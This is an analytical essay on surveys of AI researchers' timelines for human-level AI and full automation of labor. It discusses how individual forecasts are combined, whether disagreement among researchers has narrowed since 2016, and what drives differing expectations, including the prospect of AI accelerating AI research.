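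Merging the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) hides a large gap between their forecasts. The waiting times to a 50% chance differ by a factor of nearly four between HLMI and FAOL, compared with a factor of two between the two forms of the HLMI question. No respondent answered the merged question, and the merged forecast of 2073 is about a quarter of a century later than the average forecast for HLMI and about four decades earlier than the average for FAOL.

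AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later editions. Anyone comparing editions has to check that the dates come from the same question and were calculated by the same rule. Otherwise, they could mistake a change in method for a change in researchers' forecasts.

### Why the choice of curve hardly matters

The gamma curve seems like an obvious suspect, because it fits some individual answers so badly. Part of the trouble lies in how the computer measures a bad fit. Squared error treats a miss of ten percentage points as equally serious everywhere, so turning someone's 90% into 99.98% costs no more than turning 50% into 60%. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead. If p is the probability a respondent gave and q is the fitted curve's value at the same point, the computer minimises the sum over the three points of

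−[p log(q) + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

By this measure, the error at 90% is about 26 times as bad as the error at 50%, because it nearly eliminates a real doubt.

When Adamczewski switched to log loss or to other standard families of curves, the combined forecast again hardly moved. He says he doesn't fully understand why, but notes that most of the gamma fits were acceptable. Averaging also helps explain the result, because errors that badly distort an individual's forecast have little effect on the average. Among 1,714 people, one curve that is ten points too high raises the average by less than 0.01 of a point. Even if 15% of the curves were ten points too high in the same year, the average would rise by only 1.5 points.

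### Where the disagreement goes

Drawing an arrival date from the linear pool is equivalent to picking a respondent at random and then drawing a date at random from that person's curve. The date is uncertain partly because you don't know whom you will pick and partly because that person is unsure. As with LEAP's forecasts, the two parts add up when measured as variance (the average squared distance from the mean), so the pooled variance is the average individual variance plus the variance of the individual means.

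Three hypothetical forecasters have curves with means of 10, 30 and 110 years and standard deviations (the square root of the variance) of 5, 15 and 50 years. The average of their means is 50 years.

| Forecaster | Mean | Individual variance | Squared distance of mean from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 25 | 1,600 |
| B | 30 | 225 | 400 |
| C | 110 | 2,500 | 3,600 |
| Average | 50 | 917 | 1,867 |

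The pooled variance is 917 + 1,867 ≈ 2,783, for a standard deviation of about 53 years. Disagreement accounts for 1,867, or about two thirds, of the variance.

The median gives a different result for the same three people. If their curves are gamma curves, A's is above B's in every year and B's is above C's, so the median curve is B's curve, with a standard deviation of 15 years. It reflects none of the disagreement, since A and C could move to 25 and 35 years, with their uncertainty changing in proportion, and the median curve would stay the same.

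Both combined curves reach 50% after about 27 years, so reporting only that date would not distinguish them. But the linear pool reaches 10% after about 7 years and 90% after about 130, while the median curve reaches 10% after 13 years and 90% after 50. A reader who took the median curve as a measure of the three experts' uncertainty as a group would greatly underestimate it.

In a real survey, the respondents' curves cross, and the median curve matches different people's forecasts in different years. It still tends to be narrower than the average curve, as Adamczewski found for every milestone he plotted.

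The variance formula doesn't work directly on the ESPAI answers, because a single "never" would dominate the result. Using logarithms of years avoids most of this problem and allows a rough estimate. In the fixed-probabilities form, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. If a typical person's forecast matched these medians and followed a bell curve in logarithms, its standard deviation would be about 0.9. The logarithms of different people's 50% dates have a standard deviation of about 0.95. Disagreement would then make up a little over half of the variance, much like the split LEAP reports across its questions.

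For FAOL the median answers were 40, 70 and 100 years, a surprisingly narrow range for an event so far away. By the same calculation, disagreement accounts for about 90% of the variance. These shares are rough, because the median answers don't represent any one person's forecast. With the 15th or 85th percentile answers instead, the share is about 60% to 70% for HLMI and 75% to 85% for FAOL. By any of these estimates, a method that ignores disagreement leaves out at least half of the variance.

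The median's one real advantage is that careless extreme answers have little effect on it. That matters a great deal when the answers are years, but much less when they are probabilities, because one respondent out of 1,714 can move the average probability by at most 0.06 of a percentage point.

### A middle with nobody in it

People often read a median as the typical expert's view, which makes sense when answers cluster around the middle. When answers form two groups, the median can fall between them, at a date few or no experts gave.

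Suppose 101 researchers estimate the chance of FAOL by 2090. Fifty say 5%, fifty say 95% and one says 50%. The median is 50%, though only one person gave that answer. If that person doesn't reply and another sceptic who says 5% does, the median drops to 5%, although opinion has hardly changed.

The mean is also close to 50%, and just as far from what nearly everyone believes. It is at least stable, since replacing the one moderate with a sceptic lowers it by less than half a percentage point. It is also the chance of arrival in the lottery. But this group has no typical researcher for either number to describe.

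The two clusters of FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 look somewhat like this. For later years, more respondents are in the high cluster and fewer in the low one, so the median curve has to climb from one to the other. Its height between them depends on the relatively few respondents in the middle. Adamczewski's histograms of the answers for single years show the two clusters directly, which no combined curve can do.

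### Is the average too cautious?

The linear pool keeps disagreement, but there is a serious argument based on *calibration* that it keeps too much. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match the frequency of events. For example, the things a calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time.

Suppose half of all software products ship on time, and two analysts forecast whether each one will. Each analyst has a private source who is right 80% of the time, and the sources err independently. An analyst whose source says yes should answer 80%, and she will be calibrated. If both sources say yes, each multiplies the odds by 4, raising them from even to 16 to 1, or 94%. The average of the two forecasts is still 80%, so it is underconfident even though each analyst is calibrated.

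Ranjan and Gneiting proved a general version of this in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010). If calibrated forecasters give different answers, a weighted average of their probabilities is not calibrated, and it is not confident enough. The usual remedy is *extremizing*, which pushes the average away from 50% and towards 0% or 100%. One common formula raises the odds to a power a greater than 1:

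new odds = (odds of the average)^a

With a = 2, the analysts' 80% becomes the correct 94%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives a further reason, which is that random error pulls people's answers towards the middle of the scale. Someone who ought to say 98% can be too low by fifty points but too high by only two, so errors near the ends of the scale don't cancel out.

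Extremizing the published HLMI curve with a = 2 would leave the 50% year at 2047, but the chance of arrival by 2031 would fall from 20% to 6%, and the chance by 2110 would rise from 80% to 94%. Anyone planning for arrival by 2031 would then be working with less than a third of the original probability.

Whether extremizing improves the forecast depends on why the forecasters agree or differ. If the two analysts had talked to the same source, their answers of 80% would rest on one piece of evidence, so 80% would be right and 94% would be overconfident. If the source were also biased, so that a "yes" from him was right only 60% of the time, the average would already be too high and extremizing would increase the error.

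AI researchers have some private knowledge, mostly about their own specialties. But they read many of the same papers and follow many of the same systems, so their forecasts aren't fully independent. The survey also contains direct evidence of shared error. Respondents were randomly assigned different questions, and the group's forecast shifted by decades depending on the question. Averaging more answers to the same question doesn't remove this error.

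Extremizing would sharpen the contradiction. In 2051 the average HLMI curve is at roughly 52% and the FAOL curve at 20%. With a = 2 these become about 54% and 6%, so the gap between two groups forecasting nearly the same event grows from 32 points to 48, and the extra confidence can't be justified for both.

Teams that extremize normally choose the power by comparing past forecasts with outcomes. Nobody can do that for HLMI, and a power that works for elections or quarterly economic figures may not suit a question about the middle of the century. So although the theorem behind extremizing is sound, the case for applying it to the ESPAI average is weak.

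### Reporting the spread

Group medians remain the usual way to report expert opinion. In spring 2026, LEAP asked participants to forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The medians are close, but they don't show whether the people within each group agreed.

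A median can be much more informative when it comes with the share of forecasters who expect the event by a later date. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* combines forecasts by taking the median of the forecasters' medians, and gives 2030 as the date by which people in the previous year's exercise expected AI to beat humans at every cognitive task. A group in which a third expected to wait a century could have had the same median. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also reports that half the forecasters expected AI to reach this level by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so this group mostly disagreed about which of the next fifteen years it would happen in.

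Quartiles can also show disagreement about probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes LEAP's 2025 forecasts of whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. It reports that a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave 30%. These figures seem to be quartiles, so they probably mean "at least 81%" and "at most 30%". Either way, many experts thought success was very likely, while many others thought it probably wouldn't happen.

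When the ESPAI papers plot an average curve, they draw a random sample of individual forecasts behind it. *2022 AI expert survey results*, a post about the 2022 edition, plots the individual gamma curves on their own and notes that almost any combination of year and probability has somebody who more or less endorses it. Such a plot makes the range obvious, but it's hard to judge by eye how many people hold each view. Adamczewski's shaded band for the middle half of respondents solves that problem. However, a band from 10% to 90% probability looks the same whether people are spread evenly across it or gathered at its two edges, so a histogram is better for a year in which opinion splits.

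Adamczewski also suggests sentences for people who have no room for a chart. His longest version gives the years when the median curve reaches 20% and 80%, and the range of the middle half of respondents at each. His shortest says that experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". That is better than a single year, but it leaves out the disagreement he worked to restore. The range shows where the median curve climbs from 20% to 80%, though most readers would probably think that most experts' dates fall within it. A quarter of respondents gave more than a 60% chance that automation would become feasible before 2048.

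A writer can separate individual uncertainty from disagreement by giving each its own sentence. For the fixed-probabilities form of the 2023 HLMI question, the two sentences might be: "The median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. Researchers' answers for a 50% chance varied widely, with the middle 70% between 7 and 50 years."

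## Whether the spread has narrowed since 2016

The typical forecast date for human-level AI has come much closer since 2016, but there is little sign that researchers agree more about it. Shorter timelines can easily be mistaken for greater agreement, because the number of years between early and late forecasts also tends to shrink when everyone expects a shorter wait.

Grace and colleagues give these midpoints for the first three editions of ESPAI, all from the average of respondents' curves:

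| Edition | HLMI reaches 50% | Wait | FAOL reaches 50% | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so the wait shortened mostly because time had passed. The date then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The form of the question can't explain that shift. In 2023, even the people given the fixed-years form, which produces later dates, gave an average wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years for both forms together in 2022.

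Chance is an unlikely explanation too. The team compared the fixed-probabilities answers from the two years using Yuen's test, which drops the most extreme answers at each end and compares the averages of the rest. If opinion hadn't changed, a difference as large as the HLMI one would turn up about once in 10,000 surveys, and one as large as the FAOL one about once in 200. But the test compares only the centres of the two groups, not their spread. There would be no difference on this test between a group that agreed on 30 years and a group scattered evenly on both sides of 30.

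The claim that timelines have shortened since 2016 also holds better for the broadest question than for the narrower ones. The forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later before it moved earlier. The 2016 survey asked about 18 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, and respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of them. The dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. Most of the movement towards earlier dates came between 2022 and 2023, when forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average change of one year.

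AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 edition in 2026, but the announcement on its front page gives no forecast years or measure of spread. The report's title describes advanced AI as "uncertain" and "sooner than we thought". "Uncertain" could mean that each researcher is unsure, that researchers disagree with one another, or both.

### When everyone halves their forecast

Suppose the 25th percentile of researchers' answers is 10 years and the 75th is 60. Then an impressive new system comes out, and every researcher halves their estimate. The quartiles are now 5 and 30 years. The gap between them has fallen from 50 years to 25, but the 75th percentile is still six times the 25th.

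The ratio is the better guide to whether researchers have come to agree about AI. Two people might agree on how much work remains, while one expects the field to finish it six times as fast as the other does. If a new system leads both to conclude that half the remaining work is done, both waits halve, and so does the gap between them. The ratio stays at six because they still disagree about the speed as much as before. The gap in years may matter more for practical decisions, such as a government's planning of its pension system, which is much easier with a 25-year range than a 50-year one.

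The passage of time has the opposite effect on the two measures:

| | 25th percentile | 75th percentile | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 years | 60 years | 50 years | 6 |
| Everyone halves their wait | 5 years | 30 years | 25 years | 6 |
| Five years pass and nobody changes a date | 5 years | 55 years | 50 years | 11 |
| Only the late group changes its mind | 10 years | 30 years | 20 years | 3 |

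In the third row, the ratio nearly doubles even though nobody has changed their mind, so a survey team should publish both measures. If both fall, as in the bottom row, researchers' views have probably moved closer together.

The published HLMI forecasts allow a rough check of this. Grace and colleagues reported that the 2016 average gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years. In the later editions, the 10% point was 2029 and 2027.

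| Edition | Wait until 10% | Wait until 50% | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9 years | 45 years | 36 years | 5.0 |
| 2022 | 7 years | 37 years | 30 years | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 4 years | 24 years | 20 years | 6.0 |

The gap has shrunk by nearly half, but the ratio hasn't fallen, so the gap alone doesn't show that the forecast has become much sharper. The ratio's apparent rise may come only from rounding, because the dates are given in whole years. If the "4 years" in the bottom row is really 4.5, the ratio is 5.3, the same as the year before.

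These are points on an average curve, which mixes disagreement with individual uncertainty. Still, a large change in disagreement should show up in them. The previous sections' rough estimates for 2023 were a standard deviation of 0.9 for a typical person's own uncertainty and 0.95 for the differences between people, both in logarithms of years. Together they imply a total of

√(0.9² + 0.95²) ≈ 1.31

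and a bell curve with that width has a ratio of about 5.4 between its 50% and 10% points, close to the ratios in the table. If the differences between people had been half as large, the ratio would have been about 3.7. None of the three editions is anywhere near that. The check can't rule out a fall in disagreement that a rise in individual uncertainty happened to cancel out, and it covers only the early half of the curve.

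The gap between the average answers to the two questions, which went to different researchers, follows the same pattern. The FAOL date was 75 years later than the HLMI date in 2016, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023, so the gap in years is slightly smaller than in 2016. But the gap has grown proportionally, because the wait for FAOL was 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2016, 3.8 times as long in 2022 and 3.9 times as long in 2023.

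### Probabilities can narrow and widen at once

A survey can also measure disagreement by the range of probabilities respondents give for a fixed horizon, such as 20 years. This avoids the problems caused by very large answers and "never", but has its own scale problem.

Each of the researchers at the two quartiles in the example is assumed to have a forecast that is bell-shaped in the logarithm of the wait, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Before the new system comes out, one expects to wait 10 years and the other 60. Afterwards, they expect to wait 5 and 30 years.

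| Chance of HLMI within | Before | Difference | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 22% and 0.3% | 22 points | 50% and 2% | 48 points |
| 20 years | 78% and 11% | 67 points | 94% and 33% | 61 points |
| 40 years | 94% and 33% | 61 points | 99% and 63% | 36 points |

The same change in forecasts more than doubles the forecasters' disagreement about the next five years and cuts their disagreement about the next forty by about two fifths, because the period they disagree about has moved closer. A writer could therefore report either polarisation or convergence by citing only the top or bottom row.

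LEAP's spring 2026 survey shows how much the spread between groups can depend on how far ahead they are forecasting. The medians for experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 3.5 hours for the longest software task AI would manage by the end of the year. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would manage tasks of eight hours or more, the medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Those medians span nine years, even though getting from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings.

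### What the editions reveal about individual answers

In 2023, the middle 70% of answers for when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 7 to 50 years, a ratio of about 7. For full automation of labor (FAOL), they ranged from 20 to 200 years, a ratio of 10. The quartiles have to be estimated. If the logarithms of the HLMI answers follow a bell curve, the quartiles are about 11 and 38 years, with a ratio of 3.6.

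Nobody seems to have published the same percentiles for 2016 or 2022, so there is no consistent series to compare. The charts don't provide the missing figures either, because Adamczewski's shaded band for the middle half of respondents covers only 2023.

There is one comparison on the same form of the same question, though it concerns individual uncertainty. The median answers for FAOL were:

| Edition | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Ratio of 90% to 10% |
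|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 4 |
| 2023 | 40 years | 70 years | 100 years | 2.5 |

Both the ratio and the gap fall for the date when the last job would be automatable. Taken at face value, the typical researcher had become more confident about that date, but this wouldn't mean that researchers agreed more. If each person's forecast narrows while the forecasts stay as far apart as before, fewer of them overlap and the group is more divided.

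This table supports only tentative conclusions because every number in it is round. When asked for a number of years, people mostly say 10, 20, 50 or 100, so a median tends to stay at one of these numbers until enough people change their answers, and then it jumps. If the last median in the 2023 row had been 150 instead of 100, the ratio would be 3.75, almost the same as in 2016.

Somebody could do a proper comparison, since AI Impacts has published the anonymised 2023 answers and Adamczewski's code is open. The simplest version would use only fixed-probabilities answers to the HLMI question from authors at the two conferences that every edition covered. For each edition, it would find the 25th and 75th percentiles of the years given for a 50% chance, and report their difference and ratio. A bootstrap would show how much each figure might vary by luck.

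Luck would limit what the comparison could find. A sample of n people estimates a standard deviation with a typical error of about

1 / √(2n)

as a share of its value, if the answers follow a bell curve. The 2022 edition had 461 usable HLMI answers, so about 230 in each form, which gives an error of about 5%. The 875 fixed-probabilities answers from 2023 give about 2%. For the difference between the two editions the error is again about 5%, and a change has to be roughly twice that to stand out. In terms of the middle 70% of answers, the ratio would have to fall from about 7 to below 6 before anyone could be fairly sure that researchers had converged. The 2016 edition had fewer than half as many respondents as the 2022 one, so a comparison that reaches back to it could miss an even larger change.

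The 2024 edition should be easier to compare with 2023, since both surveys are large. If its forecast dates are earlier, as the title suggests, its gap in years will probably be smaller, but the scale effect alone could cause that. If every 2023 respondent had forecast a wait a quarter shorter, the middle 70% would have run from about 5 to 38 years, and the gap would have dropped from 43 years to 32 without respondents agreeing any more.

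### Other ways to be misled

The survey has grown, and a larger sample narrows the confidence band around the average but widens the full range from the earliest answer to the latest, because it is more likely to include extreme answers. Sample size has no consistent effect on the quartiles, which is a good reason to use them. The survey had 1,580 respondents in 2024, down from 2,778 the year before. If the same share of people got each question, the confidence band should become about a third wider, even without any increase in disagreement among researchers.

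ESPAI's move from two venues to six in 2023 could also matter, because different conferences attract people with different views. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people in 2018 at two large general AI conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and at HLAI, a conference about human-level AI. Every forecast in the survey differed by conference to a statistically significant degree. HLAI attendees gave earlier dates and were less uncertain about them. Adding or dropping such a conference could therefore change a survey's midpoint and spread even if no one changed their mind.

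This probably didn't happen to ESPAI in 2023. Grace and colleagues compared authors at the original two conferences with authors at the four new venues and found similar opinions. The arithmetic is reassuring as well. Suppose that half the respondents had come from new venues where the typical wait was twice as long. In logarithms, a factor of two is 0.69, and each half would sit 0.35 from the overall centre. The standard deviation would rise from 0.95 to

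√(0.95² + 0.35²) ≈ 1.01

which is only 6% more. People at the same venue disagree so much that a difference between venues hardly adds to the total.

Changes in who responds could be a larger problem, because nobody can check them as directly. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023. If researchers who think the subject is silly became less willing to respond, there would be fewer late forecasts, and the remaining answers would look more alike. If more worried researchers responded after ChatGPT, they could have had a similar effect by adding early forecasts.

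Forecasts of the years remaining can't fall below zero, which distorts both the gap between the quartiles and their ratio. A researcher who expects HLMI in 5 years can bring the date forward by at most 5 years, while one who expects it in 50 can bring it forward by up to 50, so the gap is likely to shrink as the milestone gets closer. The ratio can grow instead, because small changes near zero have a large effect on it. If the lower quartile goes from 2 years to 1 and the upper one stays at 20, the ratio doubles from 10 to 20 because a few people moved their forecasts by a year. If a quarter of respondents think the milestone has already arrived, the lower quartile is zero and the ratio is undefined. It would then be more useful to report the share who think it has arrived and how far apart the others' forecasts are.

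ESPAI still asks about every task from its 2016 questionnaire, whether or not the survey team thinks machines can already do it. When one respondent says a task is "already done" and another says it is five years away, they may disagree about what counts as doing the task, or one of them may not have seen the latest system.

Researchers can also agree about policy while disagreeing about dates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher might want that because they expect HLMI in five years and think nobody is ready, or because they think today's systems already do harm, even though they expect HLMI to be a long way off. A growing majority for slowing down would therefore be compatible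 with any spread of timelines.

### Asking the same people again

Each edition of ESPAI surveys a new sample of authors. The field grows quickly, and many people who published in 2022 were students or in other jobs in 2016, so the answers could change because the respondents are different or because researchers changed their minds. Distinguishing the two requires a panel survey, which asks the same people the same question twice.

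In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed respondents from the 2016 survey and recruited new ones from the same two conferences (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They believe this was the first time anyone had recontacted a group of people for a forecast of AI progress. The newly recruited researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, which wasn't significantly different from the 2016 result. This is consistent with ESPAI, whose forecast changed little between 2016 and 2022. But this compares different groups of people, and two groups can have the same midpoint even if one is far more divided.

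The best recent panel data come from LEAP, which repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Between 2025 and 2026, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

Nearly as many panelists moved up the scale as moved down, so there was no mass movement in either direction. These percentages don't show whether the panel became more united, because that depends on who moved. Opinions drew together if those who moved up had started near the bottom of the scale and those who moved down had started near the top, but they drew apart if the optimists about AI's impact moved up and the doubters moved down.

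Even a table of who moved could mislead. Suppose every panelist has a settled view but reports it with some random error, so that a person who believes 7.5 might write 7 one day and 8 the next. The highest answers in the first round will tend to come from people whose errors were upward. In the second round their errors are as likely to go either way, so on average their answers fall. The lowest answers rise for the same reason. The panel as a whole stays as spread out as before, because other people's errors move their answers to the extremes, but anyone following only the people who started at the extremes would see them converge. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Comparing the panel's interquartile range in each round, rather than individual movements, avoids the problem.

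The LEAP question also measures impact, and a panelist's impact forecast can change independently of their timeline. A panelist who moves AGI from 2045 to 2032 should normally expect a larger effect by 2040, but may also decide that companies will be slow to adopt it, and leave the impact forecast at 8. Another may keep the same date for AGI but raise the impact forecast because today's systems are already changing more jobs than expected. So the 74% doesn't show that three quarters of experts kept their timelines. LEAP would have to put its spring 2026 question about AGI to the same panelists again to find that out.

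### Forecasters who moved their dates both ways

Few respondents to large surveys publish their reasons or keep a public record of their revisions, but some full-time forecasters do. The AI Futures Project, which published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, is a good example because it has moved its dates both earlier and later.

In 2025 members of the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Their forecasts then moved later. As late as August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and Lifland and colleagues describe him as the most bullish of them, so the others' dates were later. By November they had all returned to 2027, a change reflected in the "After All" in the post's full title. A scenario is a single storyline, not a median forecast, so the earlier shift to later dates may have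 been smaller than it looks.

These changes are small compared with the disagreement among researchers. Kokotajlo's date moved by about two years, while the middle 70% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 were spread over 43 years, so a forecaster can change direction twice in eighteen months and stay in the same part of the range.

Everyone in the group came to expect the same year. But they work together, share a model and were responding to the same new estimate of how fast AI progress was accelerating, so their agreement is weak evidence that the wider field is converging. Forecasts across the field could even be spreading out. If people with early dates move them earlier and people with late dates keep theirs, the average gets earlier and the gap between the two groups widens.

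## Why some researchers expect it soon and others late or never

The ESPAI team has checked whether earlier or later dates go with several traits of researchers, such as their experience and whether they work in a company or a university. Only the region where someone studied shows a clear link, and it explains little of the disagreement.

### What background explains

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took it in North America. In the two countries with the most respondents, the medians were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Many of the respondents who had studied in Asia lived elsewhere by the time of the survey, so the gap isn't just a difference between Asian and American laboratories.

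In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than all other respondents did, down from a gap of 44 years in an earlier survey. Part of the drop must have come about because respondents in general expected a shorter wait, and the comparison group now included Europeans.

Region probably explains little of the disagreement, even though the 11-year gap is nearly half the overall wait of 24 years. If the midpoints of the two groups were about 17 and 28 years, which would fit the overall figure, region would account for only about 7% of the variance in the logarithms of people's answers. Within each group, the longest wait in the middle 70% of answers would be nearly seven times the shortest. If you picked one researcher from each group at random, the one who studied in Asia would give the earlier date about 65% of the time, compared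 with 50% if region made no difference. Even the 44-year gap of 2016 would explain only about a fifth of the variance, assuming equal numbers from the two regions and as much variation within each region as in 2023.

Seniority and citation counts didn't predict researchers' forecasts in 2016, and time in the field and citations had no significant effect in 2023. But the 2023 comparisons used groups of only 36 to 65 people, and their answers varied widely. Even if the most experienced quarter of researchers expected a wait 40% longer than the least experienced quarter did, the survey could easily have missed it. The results therefore rule out a very large effect of seniority but not a moderate one.

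The 2023 results by workplace and prior thought cover how good or bad researchers expect HLMI to be, not when they expect it. Industry and academic researchers gave similar answers, but answers differed more by prior thought. Among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 71% gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about them little. Grace and colleagues point out that worry may have led people to think about the subject. In either case, a person can become more worried about HLMI without expecting it any sooner.

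### Whether present methods are enough

Many researchers doubt that companies can reach human-level AI by making today's systems bigger. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers. According to Voss's *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026), 76% of them thought scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. François Chollet, who created a well-known test of machine reasoning, argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had delayed AGI by five to ten years.

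The doubters' best argument is that today's models need enormous amounts of data to learn things a person picks up from a few examples, and that they don't learn on the job as a new employee does. If fixing these problems takes a new idea, a chart of past progress can't show when someone will have it.

On the other side, existing methods have kept working even though people have often predicted that they would stall. Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that four sources of progress would last through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and building software that lets them act as agents. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he reports that all four have kept working so far.

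The AAAI result is also weaker evidence about dates than it seems. Respondents judged whether *current approaches* would be enough, and someone who thinks a new idea is necessary may expect that idea within two years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel holds roughly this position. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he writes that he has spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He still expects superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030, because he thinks AI will soon be good enough at AI research to close the remaining gap.

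Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made a similar argument in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion with Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil that Patel hosted. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. Both arguments depend less on whether today's methods are enough than on whether AI can find better ones.

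### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI can do AI research, each improvement helps produce the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Better AI makes research faster, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

The date depends heavily on the balance between the two. In this simplified example, the first doubling of AI's abilities takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes 25% less time than the one before, the same time, or 25% more.

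| Each doubling takes | First three doublings (months each) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 25% less time | 12, 9, 6.75 | 3.8 years |
| The same time | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 25% more time | 12, 15, 18.75 | 33 years |

After the first year, all three cases look the same, so two researchers could agree about everything AI has done so far and still forecast dates thirty years apart.

The best evidence on the current pace comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. It reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the speed-up to help from AI,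 and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

These findings are uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

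The report changed some forecasts sharply. In August, the AI Futures Project wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its timelines had barely moved. By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by then.

They then estimated when a company would prefer automated AI researchers to the best human ones. Extending the recent trend in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, gives a date before the end of 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, although Lifland and colleagues warn that these estimates may be too optimistic. Their full model, limited to the cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. So their case for 2027 doesn't depend entirely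 on the feedback loop, which matters more for what happens afterwards.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Erdil accepts that such a loop is possible but thinks there is too little evidence for it. To produce ten years of progress in six months, AI would have to learn to use a fixed supply of chips and data many factors of ten more efficiently before its progress slowed. He gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. A doubled pace of research at one company is consistent with either view, because a useful new tool can double the pace once without leading to further speedups.

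Researchers generally don't dismiss the feedback loop. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median respondent gave about an even chance that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty years.

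The most important difference between the two sides may be whether they expect AI research to be automated before or after most other intellectual work. Respondents to the same survey gave a later date for automating AI researchers than for HLMI, which suggests that they see research as some of the hardest work to automate. If AI research is among the last work to be automated, the feedback loop starts too late to bring the date of HLMI forward much. The AI Futures Project expects the opposite order, with AI research automated first and other intellectual work soon after.

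### Chips, data and experiments

AI researchers run experiments that can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, in addition to thinking and writing code. In a 12-month project, experiments might take six months and everything else the other six. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.6 months. Even a much more capable AI couldn't reduce that below six months unless the experiments changed too.

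People who expect a fast feedback loop reply that better researchers need fewer experiments. If AI chooses experiments well enough to halve the number needed, the same project takes 3.6 months. This is why Lifland and colleagues build much of their forecast on "research taste", the ability to pick experiments worth running. They also stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

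ESPAI respondents seem to think cheaper computing matters a great deal to AI progress. In the 2023 survey, they estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much of each input, such as researchers' effort, funding or better algorithms. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most. Their answers varied widely, and so many answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

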